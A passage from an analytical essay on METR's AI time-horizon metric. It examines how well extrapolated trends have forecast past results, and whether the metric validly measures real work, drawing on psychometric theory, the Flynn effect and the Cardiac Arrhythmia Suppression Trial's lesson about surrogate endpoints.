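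Farmer and Lafond's data suggests a looser standard. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, both in natural logarithms. A seven-month doubling is an improvement of 1.19 a year. The fastest improvement in their data was 0.84, for DNA sequencing, so the relation may not hold at this rate. If it does, a forecast made from five yearly changes should typically be off by a factor of about four after 20 months. The seven-month rule was off by a factor of 4.5.

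By that standard, the size of the miss was ordinary. The comparison also hardly depends on whose completion times METR uses, because raising every human time to a power multiplies the growth, the shocks and the miss by the same number.

### When the task suite changes

The test's starting value of 50 minutes came from TH1, and its final value of 27 hours came from TH2. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the November update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

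METR's previous change of suite, from TH1 to TH1.1, shows how much the choice of suite can affect a forecast's apparent accuracy. METR re-estimated 14 systems on the new suite. The horizon of the original GPT-4, from March 2023, fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The change also affected how well the seven-month rule fits the 23 months between that GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On TH1, the rule predicts a horizon of 55 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the measured 56. On TH1.1, it predicts 36 minutes, well below the measured 60.

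The change also revised the past estimates that forecasters had been using. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to then. In January 2026, TH1.1 gave 89 days for the whole period since 2024. A strict backtest from August 2025 has to use the figures available then, even though better ones exist now.

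METR also sometimes revises its results without changing the task suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A forecast that was slightly too low in February could therefore have become slightly too high in March without anyone retesting an AI system.

TH2 makes it hard to score even a simple prediction about the pace of growth. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow down in 2026 or 2027, as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) so quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on TH1.1 in November 2025. Comparing that directly with 27 hours a year later gives a doubling time of 5.1 months, which looks like the start of a slowdown. But Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, which doesn't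 look like a slowdown.

One explanation is that TH2 gives the same systems shorter horizons than TH1.1 does. If the 27-hour system came out in November 2026 and is on the 3.6-month doubling trend, the trend was at 2.7 hours when Opus 4.5 appeared, about half the horizon that TH1.1 gave Opus 4.5. If the system came out in September, the trend was at 3.9 hours, and the TH1.1 horizon was 1.4 times as long. Opus 4.5 may instead have been above the trend, in which case the two suites could give it the same horizon.

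Running the same systems on both suites would help convert horizons from one suite to the other. But METR considers any TH1.1 horizon above 16 hours unreliable, so the old suite can't reliably measure the systems that would show whether the forecast was right. The forecaster has to derive the conversion from weaker systems and assume that it also holds for stronger ones.

Anyone publishing a forecast of this kind should therefore name the task suite and the version of the analysis that will be used to score it, and say what to do if METR replaces them. Otherwise, people may score it against loose descriptions. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Someone who reads that as 40 hours would score the forecast against an outcome nearly 50% higher than METR's figure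 of 27 hours.

### Forecasts that people published

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, each at least once. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if horizons that long could still be measured.

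With less than a month of the year left, the best horizon on TH2 is 27 hours, very close to the January median and far below the March guess. We can't use TH1.1 to compare the two forecasts because both are above its 16-hour limit.

I don't think anyone can say yet whether Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours or March forecast of 100 hours was better. Both were about the kind of tasks METR was using at the time, so the 27 hours on TH2 has to be converted to TH1.1 before it can be compared with them. The halfway point between the forecasts on a logarithmic scale is 49 hours, so the March forecast was closer if 27 hours on TH2 correspond to more than 49 on TH1.1, a ratio of 1.8. The rough comparison using Opus 4.5 gave ratios of 1.4 and 2.0, one below that threshold and one above it.

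METR's own long-range forecast has not been resolved yet. Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even if growth now returned to its earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, a horizon of 27 hours would reach 167 hours in about June 2028, near the start of that range.

Forecasts have also overestimated the speed of progress. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes on TH1. AI systems passed 8 hours by the following February, so the fast scenario was about half a year too early.

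Forecasts about AI from the same period aren't independent. If progress sped up after 2024, every forecast that assumed the older pace would be too low for the same reason. We may learn little more from a hundred such forecasts than from a handful. Farmer and Lafond's evidence is stronger in this respect, because a shock to the price of polyester is usually unrelated to a shock to the price of hard drives.

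### Four curves through the same points

Several curves can fit the same past data closely and then give different forecasts, so a close fit doesn't show how well a curve predicts later results. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026) fitted four such curves to METR's TH1.1 results, using an item response model in which ability depends on release date.

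In the linear version, ability rises steadily and the horizon doubles at fixed intervals, every 4.3 months on Moss's estimate. Growth speeds up in the quadratic version, can speed up or slow down in the power-law version, and has a ceiling in the saturating version. Moss compared the four versions with a leave-one-out score, which estimates how well a model would predict one result after being fitted to all the others. The scores differed by at most about six points, close enough that Moss considers the fits equally good.

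| Shape | Average date for a one-month horizon | 95% interval | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic curves give dates that differ by 10 months for reaching the one-month horizon and by 31 months for reaching the 125-year horizon. Moss also warns that the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact.

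The leave-one-out score can't settle the disagreement. It measures how well the model predicts one result after being fitted to the others, including results for the same AI system, but a forecaster has to predict results for systems that don't exist yet. A better test would fit the four curves to systems released before some date and score them on systems released later.

Adding older data does little to help distinguish the curves. A METR researcher replied to Moss that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit all of it. Moss refitted the curves to the combined data and found their scores even closer, within about three points. Every smooth curve had trouble fitting a visible kink in the record.

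In 2025, METR had ruled out some other shapes for the trend. An exponential fitted the horizons up to March of that year much better than a straight line in hours, and better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Moss tried a curve similar to the hyperbola with the newer data, and the estimated date of infinity stayed close to Moss's starting assumption.

Comparing Moss's dates with the newest figures depends on whether a "month" means a working month of 167 hours or a calendar month of about 730 hours. If the horizon was five hours in late 2025 and doubled every 4.3 months, it would reach a working month in autumn 2027 and a calendar month in summer 2028. Only the calendar month is close to the linear curve's September 2028, so Moss seems to have used calendar months.

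If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, it would reach 730 hours in April 2028. That date falls between the quadratic and linear dates and inside all three intervals. Someone who assumed a month of working hours would get September 2027 and wrongly conclude that progress was already faster than the linear curve predicted.

The horizon measured in November 2026 is better evidence than the April 2028 date, which is itself only a forecast. Moss's dates imply a November 2026 horizon of roughly 22 hours on the linear curve and roughly 40 on the quadratic one. The measured 27 hours is closer to the linear curve. But if we have to double it to convert TH2 hours into TH1.1 hours, it is closer to the quadratic one, so nine more months of data still don't show which curve fits better.

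### How far ahead a passed test reaches

If a rule passes a backtest, there is some reason to trust its forecasts of the same quantity, measured in the same way, over the lengths of time tested. The time horizon's record since early 2025 covers forecasts 5 to 21 months ahead. That is useful for planning a year ahead, but it provides almost no evidence about 2032.

The amount of past data also limits how far ahead a trend can be forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, new shocks and error in the estimated growth rate contribute equally when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the past data, m. Beyond that point, error in the growth rate matters more. Someone who trusts only the trend since the start of 2024 has about three years of data, so their forecast for 2030 depends mostly on whether those three years gave the right slope.

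Repeating the test from more starting dates helps, but overlapping tests reuse much of the same evidence. GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all exceeded the seven-month rule's forecasts, but all three comparisons start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and share the same five months of unusually fast progress. Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 forecasts also overlapped, so they generated artificial cost histories with the same lengths and overlaps, forecast those in the same way, and checked whether the real errors looked like the artificial ones. A single series less than eight years old doesn't allow such a convincing correction.

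A forecast can also go beyond the tested range of the scale while staying within the tested range of time. The current trend reaches 167 hours ten months after METR's latest figures, but 167 hours is six times the longest horizon anyone has measured. The relationship between task length and difficulty for AI systems may be different for tasks that long.

The past misses show roughly how large an error to allow for. Over 11 months on TH1.1, even the better of the two rules forecast too low by a factor of 1.7. If we allow for an error of a factor of two in either direction, the current trend reaches 167 hours between May and December 2027.

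## Testing whether the number measures what it is named after

Suppose the best time horizon reaches 167 hours in September 2027, as the current trend implies. The forecast would be right about METR's number, but that wouldn't show that AI systems could do a month of a software developer's work. Success on METR's tasks might depend on something narrower than the ability to do that work, or on a mixture of skills that don't always go together. Psychologists have argued about how to check this kind of claim since the 1950s, and they still disagree about what makes a measurement valid.

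### What makes a measurement valid

The simplest check compares a test with a criterion, an outcome that the tester wants to predict. An airline can test applicants for pilot training and see a year later who completed the training successfully. This doesn't work for an attribute like anxiety, because nobody accepts any single outcome as the definitive measure of it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed writing down how the attribute should relate to other things and testing as many of those relations as possible. The paper called these relations a nomological network. An anxiety score, for instance, should rise before an exam, fall after a sedative and have little to do with vocabulary. If one of these predictions fails, the test may be bad, the theory of anxiety may be wrong or the experiment may have gone badly, and finding out which takes further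 experiments.

The network lets psychologists check a test without a perfect criterion, but building one takes work. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to do it, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. The time horizon has the beginnings of a network, since it rises with the ECI and with release date. But we have no theory of how ability at software work should relate to much else.

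A measure of the wrong thing can also fit the expected correlations. Among primary-school children, shoe size rises with vocabulary, school year and the difficulty of the books they read, as a measure of reading ability should. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Shoe size fails because reading ability has no effect on it. This definition is close to what people ordinarily mean by measuring. The usual objection is that the causal requirement is hardest to check where it matters most. "Software ability", for example, may just be a label for a collection of skills, in which case no single attribute causes the scores. The American standards for educational testing avoid this problem by treating validity as a property of each use of the scores. On that view,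 time horizons could be valid for comparing two coding systems but invalid for planning a company's staffing.

Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, raises the more basic objection that an attribute can exist, and cause scores, without being a quantity. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he divides measurement into a scientific task, showing that the attribute is quantitative, and an instrumental task, building a procedure to estimate it. Michell argues that psychologists skipped the scientific task by adopting a definition of measurement that didn't require it. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he adds that they hardly recognise that they are assuming the attribute is quantitative, and that looking quantitative has brought the field money and prestige.

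Michell wants psychologists to test the assumption with a theory called additive conjoint measurement. The following example uses invented success rates to show how such a test could look for AI systems.

| | Hard task | Medium task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Middling system | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Strong system | 40% | 70% | 80% |

In the table, stronger systems do better on every task, and every system does better on easier tasks, so we can rank both. But suppose success depends only on ability minus difficulty, as in the Rasch model. The middle system does better on the hard task (30%) than the weak system does on the medium task (20%), so the gap in ability between the weak and middle systems must be larger than the gap in difficulty between the medium and hard tasks. The strong system does better on the medium task (70%) than the middle system does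 on the easy task (60%), so the gap in ability between the middle and strong systems must be larger than the gap in difficulty between the easy and medium tasks. Together, these imply that the strong system should do better on the hard task than the weak system does on the easy one. It does worse (40% against 50%), so no set of abilities and difficulties fits the table.

This check, called double cancellation, uses only the order of the success rates, so Lewis's objection that the logistic curve determines the spacing of the ECI would not apply to it.

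With eight runs per task, though, a difference between 40% and 50% could easily be luck. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, reply that Michell's argument applies to older test theory but is largely irrelevant to item response theory, whose models allow for error. They also argue that data can test such a model only as a whole, not the assumption that the attribute is quantitative by itself. Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answers that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models. He adds that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts, so someone confident about the rest of the model can use the data to test the part in doubt.

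Michell seems right that a good fit isn't enough to show that a scale measures a quantity. If you asked people whether they live in Europe, in France, in Paris and on the Île Saint-Louis, their answers would form a perfect scale from 0 to 4, since anyone who says yes to a later question says yes to all the earlier ones, but nobody would call the total an amount of anything. METR's data would also make a poor test of double cancellation. A system usually gets the same result every time it attempts a given task, so most of the success rates in the table would be 0% or 100%. Such results can be used to rank systems but give very little information about the distances between them.

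The statistician David Hand describes an alternative called pragmatic measurement, in which the procedure that produces the number also defines the attribute. For the Apgar score, for example, a doctor or midwife gives a baby 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour a minute after birth, and adds them up. Nobody had a concept of an Apgar quantity before Virginia Apgar devised the score, and the step from 3 to 4 doesn't need to equal the step from 8 to 9. The score is good if it helps staff decide which babies need attention.

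In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) criticises a similar habit, treating a test score as if it were the attribute. Total scores always put people in a single order, but the attribute may have no such order. And if the score is the attribute, we can't ask whether the test is biased. METR instead treats the different horizons that the same system gets on TH1 and TH1.1 as estimates of the same thing, one better than the other. If each suite defined its own attribute, the difference would need no explanation. Hand's account is enough for predicting the next horizon on a fixed suite, but it can't support a claim that AI systems have become more able in some sense that holds beyond the suite.

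### A fair test that needs two prediction lines

The psychologist Roger Millsap proved in 1997 that a test which predicts equally well for everyone generally can't also measure everyone in the same way.

A test has measurement invariance if people with the same true ability get the same spread of scores, whichever group they belong to. It has prediction invariance if the same line correctly relates scores to a later outcome in every group. Suppose each person's score on a test is their true ability plus random error. True ability has a mean of 0 in group A and 1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Within each group, 80% of the variance in scores comes from true ability, so the test's reliability is 0.8. The random error has the same distribution in both groups at every level of ability, so the test has measurement invariance.

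Now take two people who both score 0.5, one from each group. The best estimate of someone's true ability is

0.8 × score + 0.2 × group mean

which is 0.4 for the person from group A and 0.6 for the person from group B. In group A, a score of 0.5 is above average, and people who score above average have had good luck more often than bad. In group B the same score is below average, so bad luck is more common. If exam results a year later equal true ability plus unrelated noise, the best predictions for the exam are also 0.4 and 0.6. A single line through the pooled data, with equal numbers from each group, would predict 0.5 for both people. That is too high for one and too low for the other.

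We can correct the predictions by biasing the test, subtracting 0.25 points from every score in group A. Someone in that group who now has 0.5 originally scored 0.75, so the best estimate of their ability is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, the same as for someone in group B with a score of 0.5. One line now predicts correctly for both groups at every score, but a person in group A scores 0.25 points lower, on average, than an equally able person in group B.

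In this model, the distance between the two groups' prediction lines is one minus the test's reliability, times the difference between the group means. It is zero only if the test is free of error or the groups have the same average, so when groups differ in average ability, equal lines are a sign of bias. Borsboom complains that psychologists and the 1999 professional standards still cited equal lines as evidence that a test was unbiased.

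*Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) shows that when a test with measurement invariance has a pass mark, it usually makes different proportions of mistakes in different groups. Suppose the pass mark in the example is 0.5, and people are suitable if their true ability is above 0.5. The test then passes 82% of the suitable people in group A and 89% of those in group B. Among those who pass, 77% are suitable in group A and 92% in group B. Equally able people have the same chance of passing in either group, but a larger share of group A's suitable people are only just above the line, where a small random error in their score can fail them.

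Real tests can have both problems. *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) used data from students who entered 176 American colleges between 2006 and 2008, and rejected measurement invariance for the SAT maths test in 74.5% of the comparisons between Black and white students. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than white students with the same underlying ability, as estimated from all the SAT sections and school grades. That estimate relies on at least one of those measures being unbiased. Nearly a quarter of the statistically significant differences between the groups' prediction lines were no longer significant after a correction for measurement error, as one would expect if error alone can separate the lines.

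AI systems can also be grouped, by developer. Suppose one developer's systems typically have horizons of 2 hours and another's typically have 8, with a reliability of 0.8 among each developer's systems when horizons are counted in doublings. If a new system from each is measured at 4 hours, the best estimates are about 3.5 hours for the first developer's system and 4.6 for the other's. A forecaster should use the developer's record in this way, but METR is right to report 4 hours for both systems because a fair measurement shouldn't depend on who built them.

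Millsap's proof concerns differences between groups, and invariance is only part of validity. A test can measure the wrong thing equally well in everyone.

### Five questions about time horizons

Nguyen and Fithian turn the general idea of construct validity into a checklist for any scale that expresses AI ability in terms of some outside property of tasks, such as human time. Put briefly, it asks:

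1. Are the tasks representative of the real work that people have in mind?
2. Is one number for each AI system and one for each task enough to describe the results?
3. Does the outside property have the same objective meaning for every task, and did someone measure it well?
4. Does it predict which tasks AI systems find difficult?
5. Do equal steps of it correspond to equal steps of difficulty all along the scale?

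Nguyen and Fithian assume that the first three answers are yes and test only the last two. The assumption is generous.

METR acknowledges that its tasks aren't representative of software work. All of them are self-contained and none includes a conversation with a person, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. Thomas Kwa therefore can't say whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project without supervision, or only with a manager's usual feedback. The tasks are also scored automatically, and AI developers can train their systems on anything that a program can grade. A benchmark that didn't overstate the systems' abilities at all would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks.

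One number per system only approximates how it performs. Nguyen and Fithian had to allow for correlation between a system's repeated runs of a task, because the system's ability and the task's difficulty didn't fully account for its results. The approximation is still good enough to predict results on unfamiliar tasks within METR's suite, but it gets much worse on non-software tasks.

The meaning of "human time" already varies within METR's suite, and it varies more between benchmarks, so an hour on one may not be equivalent to an hour on another. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Kwa and a colleague estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, most of which had no proper human timings. For the AIME, a three-hour maths contest with 15 questions, Kwa, who had taken it four times, divided the three hours among the questions by assuming that the longest takes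 five times as long as the shortest. For visual computer use, they used the lengths of recorded demonstrations.

Human time strongly predicts failure on METR's own tasks. Each doubling of it multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. In the study of other benchmarks, METR treated a horizon as meaningless if this multiplier was below 1.28 for more than half of the AI systems. The evidence on comparability is more mixed because of the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

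### Where the horizon changes or disappears

The results from mid-2025 show how much a time horizon depends on the kind of work.

| Kind of task | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Estimated by another method | About 20 months |
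| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Computer use here means operating websites and ordinary programs, often by looking at the screen and moving a mouse. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* reports that people completed about 73% of the tasks on one such benchmark, OSWorld, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40%. Those scores are long out of date, but they help test an assumption behind the comparison. METR had only overall percentages for OSWorld, so it had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. The assumption matters little here. If every task took the median time, a system scoring 40% would have a horizon of about 70 seconds. Halving or doubling the assumed steepness changes that to 44 or 89 seconds, still far below an hour.

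One likely reason for the gap is that AI systems controlled the mouse poorly. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. If poor mouse control explains the gap, the short horizon reflected it more than difficulty with longer work. Physical tasks show a similar gap. METR puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about two minutes for making coffee.

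Video length is only weakly related to whether a model answers questions about the video correctly. On a benchmark called Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos of under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its accuracy would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long, but this doesn't mean Gemini could do 17 hours of work. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a stronger relationship, METR ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video is needed for the answer. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, and the confidence interval included zero.

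This is weaker evidence against human time than it looks, because video length isn't the time a person needs to answer a question, since they can skip to the right scene. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't involve more steps than questions about short ones, but it found no human timings to check against.

SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs with the prices that clients paid, is harder to explain. A job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, but the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with price. The skills involved look much like those in METR's suite, and Kwa wrote in January 2026, "I still don't know why this is." Prices may be a poor guide to hours, or human time may be a poor guide to difficulty on jobs that METR didn't select. The evidence can't separate the two explanations, and only the second would count against the time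 horizon. Mertens and colleagues, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, also found in 2026 that human time was a weak guide to AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

The doubling time is more similar across domains than the horizon is, though driving is a large exception. All the benchmarks with usable horizons were consistent with exponential or slightly faster growth. METR warns that people tend to publish benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would make fast growth look more universal than it is. A careful label for the main chart would be "time horizon on self-contained software tasks that a program can score". The short name makes it easy to apply the 27-hour figure to office work, which nothing in the method supports.

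### Scholl's objection

Adam Scholl doubts that any relabelling would be enough. In *The "Length" of "Horizons"* (2025), Scholl argues that there are different kinds of difficulty, which can't be compared using a common unit of time. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes no sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand and persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war would also be difficult in different ways. Scholl also can't see how to describe what was special about Isaac Newton as a long time horizon.

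Scholl's second argument is about METR's tasks. Anyone who writes an automatic test for a problem already knows what a solution looks like, but many important problems are hard because nobody knows that yet. Scholl compares forecasting transformative AI from these tasks to forecasting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records.

Readers replied that the case for the time horizon was never theoretical. One compared it to scaling laws, the regular relationships between the size of an AI system and its errors in predicting text. They hold even though no one derived them from first principles, and the 2025 paper likewise mostly defends an observed trend. Another reader questioned the example of Newton. Working memory limits human thinking, so it helps explain why some people are cleverer than others, but it would explain little about creatures that had far more than they needed. Similarly,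 a good measure for AI systems might be useless for people.

The reply is a good defence of the trend, and Scholl largely accepts it as one, allowing that odd measures sometimes predict things and citing Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete abstract patterns. But an empirical defence covers only what people have observed, which here is horizons on software tasks. The record gives no comparable support to a forecast of when AI systems will make discoveries like Shannon's, because the suite contains no such tasks and nobody has shown where they would fall on the scale. That forecast also requires an argument that writing software and making discoveries draw on the same ability, which is a claim about measurement.

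Scholl's examples are a weaker objection within METR's task suite, where most tasks come from related fields and the logarithm of the time humans take does predict success. People can often rank things of one kind, and even judge how far apart they are, even if they couldn't compare them with things of another kind.

### The Flynn effect

IQ tests have shown a similar trend for decades. Publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition, so a rise shows up only when the same people take an old edition and a new one. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, collected 73 such American studies and reported in 1984 that scores had risen by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points a decade. A forecaster who extended that line would have made accurate predictions for some time.

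Flynn didn't believe that rising IQ scores meant people had become so much more intelligent. At 3 points a decade, an average person from a century earlier would score 70 by today's standards, a level that psychologists associate with intellectual disability. Young Dutch men gained about 20 points in 30 years on a test of abstract patterns. If their intelligence had risen that much, the share above the old 140 mark would have grown from 0.4% to 9%, and people should have noticed the increase in geniuses. Flynn concluded in 1987 that IQ tests measure something only weakly connected with intelligence. Others proposed that schooling, smaller families or better nutrition had improved some real abilities, or that people had got used to tests.

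Tests of measurement invariance can partly check whether a change in a score reflects a change in what the score is named after. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes their use in comparisons over time as well as between groups. The parts of an IQ test can depend on general ability to different degrees. If, for example, a one-unit rise in general ability adds 0.8 to the vocabulary and puzzle scores and 0.4 to the memory score, then a half-unit rise should add 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, provided nothing else changes. If the puzzle score rises by 0.8 and the vocabulary score hardly moves, a change in general ability cannot explain both results.

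Jelte Wicherts and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2004 on five sets of scores from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, using models with several underlying abilities instead of one. Invariance between generations failed in all five. Some parts of the intelligence tests had become easier for people of the same underlying ability, so the gains weren't simply gains in the abilities the tests were supposed to measure. People did get better at the puzzles, but calling this a rise in intelligence of 3 points a decade is unjustified, even if the trend is a straight line.

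The same check would work on generations of AI systems, and METR has done part of it. As tasks take humans longer, success on METR's own suite falls about as steeply for strong systems as for weak ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the relationship between human time and success looked strong for GPT-4 Turbo but weak for the much better Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the sample was small.

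Culpepper and colleagues call equal steepness "weak invariance". Strong invariance would also require tasks to keep their relative difficulty. To test for it, someone could estimate the difficulty of METR's tasks once using only systems from before 2025 and once using only later ones, then check whether the two sets of estimates differ by more than a constant shift. If debugging had become much easier relative to machine-learning tasks that take humans just as long, the rising horizon would combine two rates of progress, and the doubling time would depend on how many tasks of each kind METR had included.

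## Testing the link from the trend to real outcomes

A software company deciding how many people to hire needs to forecast something outside METR's task suite, perhaps how many hours of engineering each new feature will take. If the company relies on the time horizon, it is using a proxy, which people measure in place of the outcome that matters because it is easier or quicker to observe.

Forecasting through a proxy takes two steps. The forecaster first extends the trend to predict a future horizon, and METR's past results give some idea of how wrong that prediction can be. The forecaster then converts the horizon into engineers' hours. A good record on the first step is no evidence about the conversion, which is a guess unless someone has recorded horizons and engineers' hours together.

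### Prentice's criterion

Medicine has strict standards for proxies because mistakes can kill people. A trial that waits for patients to die is slow and needs thousands of them, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. The biostatistician Ross Prentice worked out in 1989 when this is legitimate. Write Z for the treatment a patient receives, S for the surrogate and Y for the true outcome. Prentice's definition requires that a valid test of whether Z affects S is also a valid test of whether Z affects Y. The main conditions for checking this are

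P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

The first line means that the surrogate helps predict the outcome. The second means that once we know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received doesn't change the prediction, so the surrogate has to capture the treatment's full effect on the outcome.

In an invented example, 4% of patients with few irregular heartbeats die each year, compared with 10% of patients with many. A drug moves 80% of the second group into the first. If both conditions hold, the death rate among treated patients falls from 10% to 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10%, or 5.2%. But if the drug also adds six percentage points of risk for everyone who takes it, the rate rises to 11.2%, even though the heartbeats have improved just as much.

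The second condition is very demanding. No finite trial can prove that two probabilities are exactly equal, and a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another with different side effects.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. By the 1980s cardiologists knew that patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very well, and doctors were already prescribing them in the hope that suppressing the beats would reduce deaths.

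The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a trial in 1987 to find out. The investigators recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who averaged at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Every patient first tried the drugs while the investigators monitored their heartbeats. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% went on to the main trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. The investigators therefore knew that the drugs improved the surrogate in everyone they randomised. They had originally planned a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit.

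In April 1989, the researchers stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide. Debra Echt and colleagues published the full results in 1991, covering an average of ten months of treatment.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
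| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that too in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who weren't taking it.

The correlation that had misled the doctors was real. Extra beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them doesn't repair the damage. The drugs also slow the heart's electrical signals, which probably made fatal rhythms more likely in damaged muscle. Doctors can learn who is in danger by comparing patients who have many extra beats with patients who have few, but they can't learn from that comparison what will happen to a patient when they change the number of beats.

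For AI systems, S could be the time horizon, Y the amount of useful work the system does, and Z how its developer built it. Systems with longer horizons may so far have done more useful work. But the next developer might lengthen the horizon in a way that increases useful work less than before, for instance by training on tasks that resemble METR's.

### Messy tasks

METR's 2025 paper lists five ways in which its tasks differ from ordinary work: they are scored automatically, there are no other agents to cooperate or compete with, resources are rarely tight, a single mistake seldom makes the whole task fail, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the AI system changes it. Kwa and colleagues broke such differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and gave each task of a minute or longer one point for each factor that applied. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8.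 They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

AI systems did worse on messier tasks, even after accounting for task length. None succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, which Witkin argues should have been the headline result. This figure is a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to office work in early 2025, when the newest of those systems came out. It is a weaker objection to the growth rate, because Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates had improved about as quickly on the messier half as on the tidier half. Even so, similar progress on tasks with messiness scores of 2 and 5 is weak evidence about work that scores 12.

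Automatic tests and manual review can also give different results for the same piece of work. In a summer 2025 progress report, METR (2025) described running an AI agent on a few real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. A horizon calculated from the tests would have been much longer than one calculated from the reviews.

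METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that no program can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A score of zero on designing evaluations shows how far behind the systems are but not how fast they are improving, since a system can score zero whether it is improving quickly or not at all.

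### Asking workers about 12,000 examples

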